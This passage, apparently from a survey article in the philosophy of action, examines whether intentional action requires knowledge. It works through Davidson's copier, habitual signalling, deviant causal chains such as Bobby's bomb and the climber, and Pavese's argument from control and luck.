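His definition of an achievement also fits only the version of the case in which the copier has a single attempt. That copier is making ten copies only if ten copies will result. If the copier can check and try again, a fire alarm might interrupt him after seven copies, and it would still be true that he was making ten. Making ten copies is then like building a helicopter, and the first premise does not apply to it. So the hidden argument applies only to the desperate copier, whom Thompson and Small had already excluded.

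### Surprising successes

Kirley's examples of the die and the nervous dancer suggest that, for him, what matters is whether a success comes from know-how, even if it surprises the agent. He calls any other success a fluke. The lottery winner's success is a fluke, and the winner knew beforehand that a win would be one. The desperate copier's success may not be a fluke, because it may show that he can press through ten sheets and could do it again.

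The copier doubts that he has this ability, but Kirley argues that people can know how to do something without knowing that they know how. In Kirley's example, Michelle has not practised for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play Beethoven's *Moonlight Sonata*. She tries, and plays it through. Her success settles the question, so she must have known how all along. According to Kirley, Thompson and Small tacitly assume that anyone who knows how to do something is in a position to know that they know how. Without this assumption, the copier's doubts do not show that he lacks know-how.

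A defender of Thompson and Small might retreat to the claim that people know they have a skill while they are using it. Michelle would then know, at each moment, that she knew how to play the notes she was playing. Kirley answers that she might brace herself for a wrong chord and then play the right one. He also imagines a deaf pianist who learns how she played only when a friend listens to a recording and tells her. She may play as skilfully as Michelle, who can hear herself play. But both pianists could still know that they were playing the sonata, even if they were unsure of particular notes. These examples are therefore better evidence about know-how than about the Practical Knowledge Principle, and Kirley still needs the single attempt to refute the principle.

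Kirley tests whether a success comes from know-how by asking whether we can assess the agent's choice of means, and its execution, as more or less intelligent. Peter is playing chess against the clock and knows that one of two procedures will force checkmate, but can't remember which. He picks one at random and wins. It would be a mistake to call his choice clever, so he did not checkmate his opponent intentionally. The copier, by contrast, has chosen a sensible method for a man with so little time, and he carries it out with the same skill that he would use to make two copies or five.

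Kirley's verdict depends on how good the man is at making the copies, which Davidson did not specify. Suppose one desperate copier can mark ten sheets nine times out of ten but underestimates himself, while another can do it only once in a thousand attempts, when he happens to press harder than he normally can. Both doubt that they are succeeding and know that they have one chance. The table shows what each side must conclude if the copies come out legible.

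| Version of the case | Davidson | Thompson and Small | Kirley |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can check and write again | Intentional, whether or not he knows | Intentional, and he knows | Intentional, and he may know |
| One attempt, by a man with the skill | Intentional without knowledge | Not intentional in the sense that matters | Intentional without knowledge |
| One attempt, by a man without the skill | Intentional, if we take his "certainly" literally | Not intentional in the sense that matters | A fluke, so not intentional |

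Neither the mundane copier nor the unskilled man threatens a knowledge condition, since the unskilled man's success really is like winning a lottery. The skilled man with one attempt is the difficult case for Thompson and Small. They have to treat him like the unskilled man because he has the same doubts, although his success is no more accidental than that of a confident colleague with the same skill. If the colleague makes his copies intentionally, it is hard to see why the skilled man's doubt should prevent him from doing so too. Thompson and Small could reply that the colleague doesn't make them intentionally either if he has only one attempt, but then their objection has nothing to do with doubt, and it implies that the jump over the stream isn't intentional either.

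Kirley thinks practical knowledge cannot be the kind of knowledge that a person loses by being unsure. He does not conclude that practical knowledge is an illusion, and he leaves open whether the copier has some other kind of knowledge.

### Acting from habit

The copier at least pays attention to what he is doing and knows that he is trying to make ten copies. Sarah Paul has argued that people can also act intentionally without noticing what they are doing. In an example that Piñeros Glasscock discusses, a woman is driving a familiar route on "autopilot". As she comes to her turn, she signals left out of habit, without realising it. Paul suggests that the driver signals intentionally, and concludes from cases like this and Davidson's that action and knowledge have no interesting necessary connection.

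Her example may be a counterexample even to Davidson's weaker requirement. The driver knows that she is driving home, but signalling is part of driving home, not the same action under another description. If she is unaware of moving the lever, there may be no description under which she knows that she is doing it.

The usual answer, which Setiya and others give, is that the driver does know she is signalling, just as most adults know their shoe size even when they aren't thinking about it. On this view, her knowledge is unconscious, or is a disposition to recognise what she is doing if the question comes up. A slightly weaker answer is that she need only be in a position to know.

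Piñeros Glasscock mentions a difficulty for both answers. In Paul's case, the driver can find out that she is signalling only by looking at the dashboard. Someone who knows their shoe size can say what it is without looking inside a shoe. If the driver has to look, she seems to be learning something new, in the way a passenger would. Even if she was already in a position to know, her knowledge would come from observation, so it would not be what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge.

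A follower of Anscombe could instead deny that the driver signals intentionally. If a passenger asked why she was signalling, she might say, "Oh, I didn't know I was", which Anscombe would treat as rejecting the question. But she could just as easily say, "Because I'm turning left". Unlike a jump at a loud noise, her signalling serves her purpose of turning, and she would have signalled right if her route had turned right. Surveys can measure how ordinary speakers classify habitual actions, but the philosophical problem is to explain what makes such an action more than a reflex if the agent is unaware of it.

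Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, proposes that intentional action requires "ability-constituting knowledge", a form of know-how which guides a person's behaviour and which the person may have no way of becoming aware of. He argues that examples of distraction threaten only the view that agents must have knowledge they can state, bring to mind or give reasons for.

Kearl introduces the idea with a puzzle about reasoning from Lewis Carroll. Someone accepts that P is true and that if P is true then Q is true, but doesn't see that Q is true. Giving them a further premise, that Q follows from the first two, would not help, because they would then need to see that Q follows from all three. They lack knowledge of how to draw the conclusion, and this knowledge is not another premise. Kearl also imagines a man who believes both premises but comes to believe Q only because a hammer hits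 him on the head. His belief fits his evidence, but he did not infer it. Kearl argues that, similarly, a person can have reasons for an action and perform it without acting on those reasons in the right way. Ability-constituting knowledge connects the reasons to the action and is not a further reason.

Kearl's main example is about cycling. To turn a bicycle right, a rider normally begins by steering slightly left. Billy is a good cyclist who believes the opposite and tells everyone so. He gets on to demonstrate a right turn, steers left first without noticing and turns perfectly. His brother Willy has never ridden a bicycle but has memorised Billy's advice, and he also manages to turn right. The brothers have the same aim and the same false belief about how to achieve it, but only Billy turns right intentionally. Kearl explains the difference by saying that Billy knows how to turn a bicycle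 and uses this knowledge, while Willy has beginner's luck. Absent-minded drivers who get home safely are like Billy.

The agent need not have access to this knowledge, so it does not matter that the driver has to look at the dashboard. Kearl also takes no side on whether know-how consists in knowing facts. He thinks philosophers who explain intentional action by its causes, as Davidson did, can accept his proposal too. They have always had trouble saying what it is for beliefs and desires to cause an action in the right way, and could now say that the agent's know-how must be among the causes or underlie the causal connection.

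However, the proposal doesn't defend either principle against the driver example. She uses her knowledge of how to signal but does not know that she is signalling. If she signals intentionally, the Practical Knowledge Principle is false, and so is the Epistemic Condition, since she has the know-how it mentions without the knowledge that is supposed to come from it. Kearl keeps a knowledge condition by changing what the agent must know.

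This know-how alone cannot make a habitual action intentional. Suppose the driver has moved house and means to go straight on, but signals left at the old turning because she has done so for years. She uses the same know-how as before, but the signal now serves no purpose of hers, and most of us would call it a slip. Kearl can accept this, because he claims only that his condition is necessary. But then the driver's intentional signal differs from her slip in how it fits with where she is trying to go, and she may be equally unaware of making either signal.

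## Why is a plan that works by accident not carried out intentionally?

A habitual slip, like signalling left at a turning the driver used to take, serves none of the driver's purposes. In stranger cases, exactly what a person wanted happens because they wanted it, yet they haven't done it intentionally. These cases are a problem for Davidson, who explained intentional action by its causes.

Davidson appealed to causes because people often have reasons that they do not act on. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, gives the example of Al, who wants a tidy lawn and would also like to annoy his neighbour, who has a noisy dog. Mowing the lawn would achieve both. Al decides that annoying people is not a worthy aim and mows because he wants the lawn tidy. Either wish would make sense of the mowing, but on Davidson's view Al's reason is his wish for a tidy lawn, because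 only that wish caused him to mow.

Davidson saw that a person's reasons can cause a movement without making it intentional. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that he could do this by loosening his hold, and the thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His wish and his knowledge caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

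Such examples are easy to produce. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul (2011) explains that one can start with an intention that causes an involuntary bodily response, then choose circumstances in which this response happens to be what the person intended.

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* explains Davidson's principled reason for not trying to complete his theory. A full list of conditions for causing an action in the right way would amount to a law that whenever those conditions hold, a certain kind of intentional action follows. Davidson thought no such strict laws could link people's beliefs and desires to their movements. Keil agrees, but thinks philosophers still have to say what deviant causal chains deviate from. These chains follow the laws of nature, which apply to the climber's trembling hand as much as to a steady one. Keil compares them to the side effects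 of a medicine, which differ from its other effects only in that nobody wants them.

### Accidents before and after the act

Barry gives two examples in which Robyn wants her cat Kim off the windowsill. Robyn knows that Kim runs away when someone waves a hand in her face, and that Kim lashes out when made to move. In one, Robyn is so nervous about waving that her hand starts to shake, and Kim sees it and leaps down. In the other, Robyn waves as she meant to, but before Kim notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the crash frightens Kim off the sill.

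Robyn does not move the cat intentionally in either case, but when her hand shakes, she has not even waved intentionally. The accident happens between her intention and her act, as it does with the climber, which philosophers call basic deviance. When the fan falls, she has waved intentionally, and the accident happens between her act and its result, which is nonbasic deviance. In Davidson's example of nonbasic deviance, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the man to death. The gunman intentionally pulls the trigger but does not intentionally kill the man.

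It does not matter whether the accident happens inside or outside the body. Keil quotes an example from Ralf Stoecker in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with something that has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and he feels better. The accident happens inside his body but after his act, so the case is like that of the pigs.

### Bobby's bomb

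The gunman's case seems simple to explain. He planned to kill the man with a bullet, and no bullet hit him. Myles Brand, Gilbert Harman and Alfred Mele have developed versions of this idea. On their view, an intention contains a plan, and a person brings about a result intentionally only if it happens according to the plan.

In *Knowledge in Action*, Gibbons (2001) devised a case for which this explanation fails. Bobby wants to kill his uncle, so he plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses a button on a remote control. He believes, with good reason, that pressing the button will set off the bomb, but he has no idea how it does so. A US National Security Agency satellite, launched to prevent such bombings, intercepts Bobby's signal and sends his uncle a warning. By bad luck, the warning goes out on a frequency that detonates the bomb. Bobby has killed his uncle, as he intended, but according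 to Gibbons he has not killed him intentionally. In *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, Pavese (2021) gives the same case, with a woman called Mary, and reaches the same verdict.

Bobby planned to press the button and blow up the house. He pressed it, and this blew up the house, so things did go according to plan. If he had imagined the signal travelling straight to the bomb, we could say that events departed from his plan, but he had not imagined any path for the signal. Gibbons points out that most of us are just as ignorant when we make a phone call or stop a car.

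One could reply that Bobby assumed nothing odd would happen. Keil agrees that every plan includes such an assumption, but the assumption does not specify which events count as odd. He compares plans to novels. Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so the novel leaves this open, whereas a real woman either has one or does not. Similarly, Bobby's plan leaves open how the signal reaches the bomb, and the satellite fills this gap without contradicting the plan.

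Adding detail to the plan does not solve the problem. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, imagines that the gunman planned to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest. The bullet hits her in the chest, but she is wearing a bulletproof vest and dies because the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife. If the plan rules out knives, we can think of another accident, and soon the plan is too detailed for anyone to have had it in mind. Even a perfect match between the plan and what happens may not be enough. In another of Di Nucci's cases, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero steers it from halfway. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen at all.

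Requiring events to match the plan perfectly would also rule out too much. Carl Ginet describes a footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand and goes in anyway. The footballer scored intentionally, even though he didn't expect the ball to take that path. To separate harmless surprises from serious ones, Christoph Lumer suggests asking whether the person would have acted the same way if they had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would still have taken the shot. But if Bobby had known that a satellite would intercept his signal and set off the bomb by mistake, he would have had no reason not to press the button, so his killing also seems to count as intentional under this test.

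Keil proposes that a deviant chain departs from the intention as the agent would spell it out after learning what happened, when they can say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." But Bobby may not say this if all he cares about is that his uncle is dead. Keil would answer that accepting an outcome afterwards does not make it intended. That seems right, but then something other than Bobby's attitude to the satellite must explain why the killing was not intentional.

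Gibbons's explanation is that Bobby did not know that pressing the button would blow up the house. Like Smith in Gettier's coin example, Bobby had a justified true belief, but information about the device's reliability justified it, while the satellite's frequency made it true. Gibbons applies the same idea to know-how. To know how to do something, a person must have a plan that works, and it must not work by accident.

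Gibbons then supposes that the trick with the satellite becomes the standard way of blowing people up. He thinks Bobby's evidence that such devices work would then be connected in the right way to the fact that this one will. Bobby would therefore know that pressing the button will set off the bomb, and he would kill his uncle intentionally. Since the signal takes the same route as before, the strangeness of the route cannot have made the original killing unintentional.

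### Cindy's lotteries

Gibbons supports this diagnosis with three stories in which Cindy buys a lottery ticket and wins. In the first, the lottery is fair and she knows that the odds against her are a million to one. In the second, she mistakenly believes, with some justification, that someone has rigged the lottery in her favour. In the third, someone has rigged it in her favour and she knows it. According to Gibbons, she wins intentionally only when she knows that the lottery is rigged. When she mistakenly believes it is rigged, she has a justified true belief that buying a ticket will make her win, but her win is as lucky as in the fair lottery.

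The stories are good evidence that a justified true belief about the means is not enough for intentional action. They are weaker evidence that knowledge is what is missing, because other explanations also fit. Gibbons admits, for example, that the mistaken Cindy's win did not go according to plan, since she meant to win through a fix and there was no fix.

Pavese revised the story of the mistaken Cindy after Yuri Cath objected to it. In the new version, Cindy thinks the shop will hand her the winning ticket. She therefore believes of one particular ticket that she will win if she buys it, and she is right. The purchase leads to the win without any strange chain of events, but Pavese still thinks Cindy clearly does not win intentionally, since nobody can intentionally win a fair lottery.

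Pavese notes that buying a winning ticket is a perfectly reliable way of winning. Anyone who explains the verdict by saying that Cindy's method was unreliable must therefore describe the method differently, perhaps as buying whatever ticket the shop hands over. This description seems better, since Cindy had no other way of picking out the winning ticket.

### When the agent knows the means

Gibbons also uses the climber to show that intentional action requires knowledge, but the diagnosis of Bobby's case does not fit the climber's. As Davidson describes him, the climber knows that loosening his hold would free him of the weight. In another of Gibbons's examples, a driver sees an accident ahead and intends to stop by braking and turning the wheel hard to the right. The driver's foot hits the accelerator instead, and the car crashes into the guardrail and stops. The driver has stopped the car,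 as intended, but not intentionally. Yet this driver surely knows that braking stops a car, just as the climber knows how to get rid of the weight.

These cases show that the Knowledge Hypothesis cannot explain every deviant case. They do not refute it, because it claims only that knowledge of the means is necessary for intentional action, not that it is sufficient. A natural response is that the knowledge must also guide what the person does. This works for the driver, whose foot did not do what the driver knew would stop the car. It is less helpful for the climber, whose knowledge helped cause his hand to loosen. To explain why that knowledge did not guide his hand, we would have to say how knowledge must cause a movement in order to guide it. This is Davidson's original problem, with "knowledge" in place of "belief".

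The Practical Knowledge Principle and the Epistemic Condition fit the climber better. He may discover that he is letting go by feeling the rope slip, much as an observer would by seeing it, so he lacks practical knowledge of it. But it seems more natural to say that he lacks this knowledge because he isn't acting intentionally than the other way round.

Followers of Anscombe who treat practical knowledge as a formal cause would disagree. According to Paul, they think their view has the advantage that deviant chains cannot arise, because an involuntary movement cannot have the form that practical knowledge gives an action. Paul argues that their view faces a different kind of deviance, in which the structure of the agent's practical thought does not match what the agent does, and that causal theories handle this kind better.

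### Movements that depend on what one intends

Many causal theorists deal with the climber by adding the requirement that a movement be sensitive to the content of the intention that causes it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this the sensitivity condition. If someone reaching for a cup had intended to take the one beside it, their hand would have moved a little further. But if the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, the thought might have unnerved him just as much, and his hand might have opened in the same way.

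Markus Schlosser similarly argues that the climber's intention moves his hand only through nervousness, which has no content, so the movement is not a response to what he intended. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that someone who kicks a ball makes many small leg movements that are not responses to the content of their wish either. Di Nucci points out that a causal theorist can accept this and say that the kick is intentional while the small movements are not.

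Christopher Peacocke raised a more serious difficulty by imagining a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates her nerves so that her body moves exactly as she intended. The case meets the sensitivity condition, because the neurophysiologist would have produced a different movement if the patient had intended something else. But Peacocke denied that the patient acts intentionally, because people must originate their own actions. He therefore added the condition that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions.

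This addition rules out too much. John Bishop describes an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain now runs through the assistant's intentional act, but it is hard to deny that the patient is moving her own body. Bishop thought this case differed from Peacocke's in its feedback. When people move, information about their limbs normally returns to their brains and helps them control the movement. The assistant leaves this loop intact, whereas in Peacocke's case any feedback goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore required that the feedback, if there is any, return to the agent. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient's brain. The patient would then meet Bishop's condition, but the case would still be deviant.

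Gibbons's treatment of the satellite suggests that if the neurophysiologist had worked reliably for years and the patient knew that she could raise her arm with this help, she might raise it intentionally, just as Bobby kills intentionally once the satellite route is standard. Peacocke would reject this. Pavese and colleagues do not apply the Knowledge Hypothesis to the simplest bodily actions, so it does not settle the matter.

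Even if the sensitivity condition helps with the climber, it does not help with Bobby, because the accident happened after his finger moved. The finger moved exactly as he intended and would have stayed still if he had intended not to press. Some philosophers have tried to extend the intention's influence beyond the movement. John Searle, for example, required intentions to remain effective throughout an action. Keil objects that nothing the gunman intends can affect a bullet once it has left the gun.

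Mele and Moser, who devised the case of Fred and the nuclear reactor, have a better answer to Bobby's case. Their analysis, which Di Nucci quotes in full, requires not just a match with the agent's plan but that the agent follow it by a reliable route, and the route's reliability must depend on the agent's control. In addition, either the action must show a reliable skill or what happens must not differ much from what the agent's evidence makes probable. Bobby's evidence presumably makes it probable that the device will set off the bomb without help from a satellite, even if he has never thought about it. Mele and Moser can therefore deny that his success is intentional without appealing to knowledge. But if his only evidence is that red buttons set off bombs, it does not favour one process over another, and they would have to rely on his lack of reliable control.

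### Explaining actions by their purposes

Other philosophers think deviant chains show that Davidson was wrong to explain actions by their causes. George Wilson, Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon explain an action by the goal the agent directs it toward. On this teleological approach, the climber's hand loosens because he is nervous, not in order to get rid of the weight, so he does not let go intentionally.

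Barry replies that accidents can come between a goal and a result just as they can come between a cause and its effect. For example, Andy is terrible at basketball but thinks he is good at free throws. He throws the ball wildly, intending to score. The ball would have missed, but an onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch and turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy directed his throw at scoring, and he scored because of it, but not intentionally. Likewise, Bobby presses the button in order to kill his uncle. The teleological account explains why he presses it, but not why the resulting killing isn't intentional.

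Sehon also has to explain, without appealing to causes, how we can tell what goal someone is acting for. He suggests looking at what they would have done in other circumstances. If Al is mowing to keep his lawn tidy, then he would have watered it if tidiness had required that, and he would not have mowed if he hadn't cared about tidiness. The climber fails this test, since his hand would have loosened in the same way even if pulling a lever had been the only way to get rid of the weight.

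To show that this test can mislead, Barry imagines that Kim the cat sits on Robyn's keyboard. Robyn is so frightened of Kim that she has less than a five per cent chance of bringing herself to do anything. She decides to move Kim, waves her hand and succeeds. In most similar situations she would have lost her nerve, but she moved Kim intentionally. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, judges the dispute to be a stalemate, because causal theorists have no causal account of what makes a chain deviant and teleologists have trouble with what would have happened in other situations.

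### Does missing knowledge explain the verdict?

The table compares the main cases. A route is reliable if it would usually lead to the result in similar circumstances.

| Case | True belief about the means | Knowledge of the means | Match with plan | Reliable route | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber whose nerves loosen his grip | Yes | Yes | No, he had not chosen to let go | No | No |
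| Driver who hits the accelerator | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gunman and the wild pigs | No, he expected the bullet to kill | No | No | No | No |
| Bobby and the satellite | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on how easily the frequency could have been different | No |
| Bobby, once the satellite route is standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cindy in the fair lottery | No, she knows the odds | No | Yes, if the plan is just to buy a ticket and win | No | No |
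| Cindy, who wrongly thinks the lottery is rigged | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cindy, who knows the lottery is rigged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes |

In each case where the person succeeds intentionally, they know the means, as the Knowledge Hypothesis requires. But a reliability requirement fits the verdicts at least as well, because it also rules out the climber and the driver. Gibbons's comparisons do not separate knowledge from reliability. When the satellite trick becomes standard, Bobby gains knowledge, but his method also becomes reliable. Cindy can know about the rigged lottery, but it is also a reliable way to win. A philosopher who thinks control is enough for intentional action can accept all of Gibbons's verdicts and say the missing knowledge is only a sign of missing control.

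Gibbons considers a related objection, that knowledge may add nothing to the explanation of an action beyond the belief, the evidence for it and the facts that make it true. Gibbons replies with the example of Greg and Marcia, who both stop at a red light to avoid a ticket. Greg presses a pedal in the family car, while Marcia squeezes a lever on her cousin's motorcycle. They have different beliefs about how to stop, and different facts make those beliefs true. To explain what their successes have in common, we have to mention something more general, that both know how to stop.

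This is a good reason not to replace knowledge with a list of particular beliefs and facts. It does not show that knowledge is the right general explanation, because Greg and Marcia both also control their vehicles and have a reliable way of stopping. Pavese adds that doing something intentionally entails succeeding, so only a state that also guarantees something about the world, as knowledge does, can explain intentional action. But a true belief guarantees something about the world too, and the mistaken Cindy has one.

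Some explanations are causal and do not mention knowledge. In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it is a strong cause of it. When the outcome is left to chance, as in a fair lottery, people see the desire as only a weak cause.

To test whether knowledge matters in its own right, we need cases where it is missing but the other factors are present. Pavese offers one based on the fake barns. Daniel has instructions to stop at any barn he finds along a road, and does not know that nearly all the barns there are fakes. He passes a fake one because it doesn't offer enough shade to wait in, and stops at the next, which happens to be real. Events match his plan and the causal chain is ordinary, but he does not know that he has stopped at a barn. Pavese thinks he did not stop at a barn intentionally, since he would have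 stopped at the fake one if it had been shadier.

Daniel is a better test of plan-matching than of reliability, because his way of finding barns is unreliable on that road. The verdict about him is also less secure than the one about Bobby, because he certainly stopped at that building intentionally, which makes it harder to say whether he stopped at a barn intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock describes a director in much the same position as Daniel, whose orders only the electrician obeys, and thinks the director is intentionally having the wiring put in.

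A variant of Bobby's case is a better test. Suppose the agency settled on the satellite's frequency years ago and never considered changing it, but Bobby is the first person to try such a bombing. Whenever anyone pressed a button like his, the warning would set off the bomb. His method is now reliable and his belief is safe. But his evidence still concerns the device, while the satellite makes his belief true, so he still resembles Smith. If he does not kill his uncle intentionally, then neither unreliability nor the risk of a false belief explains why, and Gibbons's diagnosis has an advantage over both. If he does, then a Gettiered belief about the means can be enough for intentional action. His success looks much less like a fluke when the frequency is fixed, so the verdict is far less obvious than in the original case.

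## Must the agent know that the chosen means will work?

Bobby's bombing is much harder to judge when the satellite's frequency is fixed, so the claim that people can't act intentionally on Gettiered beliefs needs more support than examples. Pavese agrees that intuitions are too unstable to support an important philosophical claim by themselves. Pavese and Gibbons therefore defend the Knowledge Hypothesis with more general arguments that start from what psychologists should be able to explain.

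### Attempts and successes

A thirsty woman reaches into the fridge for a bottle of water. Many philosophers of mind would explain this by her desire to drink and her belief that the bottle is there. On this view, whether her attempt succeeds depends on what is in the fridge and not on her mind, so psychology explains only why she tried. Stephen Stich, who held that psychological explanations must be based only on a person's current inner state, wrote that "what knowledge adds to belief is not psychologically relevant".

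Gibbons thinks this gives up too much. Suppose Alice stops her car at a red light because she wants to avoid an accident. If psychologists may not mention the brakes, they cannot fully explain why she stopped. Nor can they fully explain why she pressed the pedal or moved her leg, since the pedal might have been stuck or her shoe glued to the floor. They can explain only why she tried. They would also lose useful generalisations, such as that people buy a certain product because it makes them feel like individuals. People buy things with all sorts of movements, so no description of their movements captures what the buyers have in common.

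Pavese criticises the assumption that an action divides into a mental part, the attempt, and a non-mental part, whatever makes the attempt succeed. If the attempt were the only mental part, Pavese argues, every successful attempt would be an intentional success. Bobby tried to kill his uncle and succeeded, but did not kill him intentionally, so Pavese concludes that the mental part of an action must include more than the attempt. Pavese supports this step with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that intentionality is a mark of the mental. But Brentano used "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts are about things, not doing something on purpose. Bobby's case may show only that an intentional success requires the right connection between the attempt and its result, and this connection need not be a state of anyone's mind.

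One might also doubt that knowledge can help to produce behaviour, since it depends partly on facts outside the head. Gibbons answers with an example about pool tables in bars. The white ball rolls back out of a pocket because it is heavy enough to trigger a spring that the other balls are too light to trigger. On the moon it would have the same mass but would weigh too little to trigger the spring. So the ball's weight releases it, even though that weight depends on where the ball is. Knowledge could similarly help to produce an action while depending on the agent's surroundings. This allows for what Pavese calls a "knowledge-centred psychology", in which knowledge has the role that belief has in explaining what the woman at the fridge does, but it does not yet show that we need one.

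### Why would a true belief not be enough?

Even if psychologists must explain successes, true belief might be enough to explain them, since a true belief, like knowledge, entails that the world is as the agent believes it to be. Pavese therefore needs a further reason to prefer knowledge.

Pavese, in *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, borrows an example from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens in which someone drops a marble into a basin and it comes to rest at the bottom. We could explain this by calculating the marble's exact path from the point where it landed, but someone who saw only this calculation might think the result was a fluke. A better explanation shows that the marble would have reached the bottom from any starting point.

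Daniel Greco applied this idea to action. A tourist in Rome believes, purely out of optimism, that a train runs to the Colosseum from the station nearest her hotel. She is right, and she gets there. But she would have believed this even if there had been no such train, and then she would not have arrived. So a true belief alone does not explain why a success is more than a fluke, whereas a safe belief would. One could object that even a tourist who knows the route might easily have been hit by a bus on the way. Pavese replies that a good explanation need only cover most similar situations, or all the relevant ones.

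This is a good reason to prefer safe beliefs to merely true ones, but a safe belief may still fall short of knowledge, as Pavese acknowledges. With the frequency fixed, even Bobby's Gettiered belief explains why the bomb would have gone off in nearly all similar situations. The argument also assumes that every intentional success has this robust kind of explanation. Pavese's example of a baseball player makes this doubtful. The player misses nineteen times out of twenty, yet Pavese allows that he hits the ball intentionally when he succeeds. His knowledge of how to bat explains how he could hit the ball, but it hardly shows that he would have hit it in most similar situations.

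### The argument from control and luck

Pavese's main argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If someone does something intentionally, it is under their control.
2. If a success is too lucky, it is not under the person's control.
3. If someone acts on a Gettiered belief about how to do something, their success is too lucky.
4. So if someone acts on a Gettiered belief about how to do something, their success is not under their control. (From 2 and 3.)
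5. So if someone acts on a Gettiered belief about how to do something, they do not do it intentionally. (From 1 and 4.)

The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. Even Carter, who denies that control requires knowledge, agrees that intentional action requires control and that control rules out accidental success.

To defend the third premise, Pavese proposes that a success is too lucky if the person would have failed in many of the sufficiently similar situations in which they tried. An archer who knows how to shoot would still miss in some of these situations, for example because of a gust of wind or a distracting passer-by. If her belief about how to shoot were Gettiered, she would miss in those situations and also in the ones where her belief was false. Pavese takes "many" to mean more than just some, and so concludes that the archer with the Gettiered belief would miss in many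 similar situations.

But a Gettiered belief can add failures without making failure common. Suppose an archer who knows how to shoot would miss in five out of a hundred similar situations, and an archer with a Gettiered belief would miss in seven. A third archer knows how to shoot but has a less steady hand and would miss in thirty. If the third archer can hit the target intentionally, seven misses are not enough to make the second archer's hit too lucky to be intentional. Whether a success is too lucky depends on how many failures the Gettiered belief adds. In Bobby's original case it may add a great many, because someone could easily have chosen another frequency, but it adds hardly any when the frequency is fixed.

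The baseball player is also a problem for Pavese's condition. He would miss in nineteen out of twenty similar situations, which is "many" by any ordinary standard, so his hit would be too lucky to be intentional. Pavese could reply that more failures are needed to count as "many" when a task is difficult, or that only situations with almost the same pitch and swing are similar enough. Either reply might allow the hit to count as intentional, but both make it harder to show that a Gettiered belief always adds enough failures to make a success too lucky.

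Hawley's example of Susie shows that luck of this kind is not the only thing that can prevent a success from being intentional. Susie smokes to annoy Joe, but what annoys him is the way she taps on her cigarette box. She taps whenever she smokes, so she would annoy him in nearly all similar situations, although Pavese calls her success "too coincidental". Her success is not intentional because she is wrong about what annoys him. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about know-how agree that it is not intentional, and we can explain this by requiring a true belief about the means, without requiring knowledge.

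### Bob the pilot

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson devised the case that has caused the most disagreement. Bob learns to fly in a simulator. His instructor, Henry, is an impostor who intends to give him bad advice and has fitted the controls with a device that randomises their effects. By chance, the device makes the simulator behave as it should, and Henry is so incompetent that he gives the same advice a proper instructor would have. Bob therefore has a justified belief about how to fly, but it is true only by luck, as in a Gettier case.

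In *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*, Cath (2014) argues that Bob can fly a real plane intentionally. Cath compares him with Joe, who learned the same things from an honest instructor in a working simulator. Bob would succeed as often as Joe, and like Joe he would steer around obstacles and begin each stage of the flight at the right time. Cath takes this kind of guidance to be part of controlling an action.

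Pavese disagrees, because Joe knows that he is following instructions that lead to successful flying and Bob doesn't. Pavese finds it very odd to say that Bob landed the plane intentionally but did not know that he was landing it by following the instructions. It does sound odd, but perhaps because it is hard to imagine that Bob does not know this. As the plane takes off, turns and descends in response to what he does, he gets better and better evidence that his instructions work. He is most likely to lack this knowledge at the start of his first flight, so we should ask about that case. Pavese and colleagues have also studied how survey participants judge Gettiered agents.

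Cath's explanation of the case leads to a more serious objection to Pavese's third premise. Bob was lucky to acquire a true belief about how to fly, but he needs no more luck when he acts on it. Bobby, by contrast, needs luck after he presses the button. Cath calls the first kind of luck "upstream" and the second "downstream". In Cath's view, only downstream luck stops people from acting intentionally.

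Pavese treats the two cases alike, arguing that Bob and Bobby could both easily have had the same beliefs when they were false. This isn't true of Bob. If the randomising device had behaved differently, he would have learned a different and useless way of flying, but the way he did learn would still have worked. Whether he would have failed in many similar situations therefore depends on which ones we count. He would have crashed in most of them if we include those in which his training went differently, but he would have done as well as Joe if we count only those in which he takes off with the beliefs he now has. The second way of counting seems more relevant to whether he controls the plane. Pavese says in a footnote that what seems to matter is whether the connection between trying and succeeding is lucky, and in Bob's case it isn't.

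Another of Pavese's examples may seem to support the opposite verdict. A surgeon happens to pick the one correct textbook out of hundreds and masters its instructions for a dangerous operation. We hesitate to say that the surgeon now knows how to perform it. But Cath argues that we are similarly reluctant to fly with Bob because strange training is normally a good reason to doubt someone's reliability. If we were certain that Bob was as reliable as Joe, we would have no reason to prefer Joe as our pilot. Our hesitation about the surgeon may have the same explanation.

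### Knowing the odds

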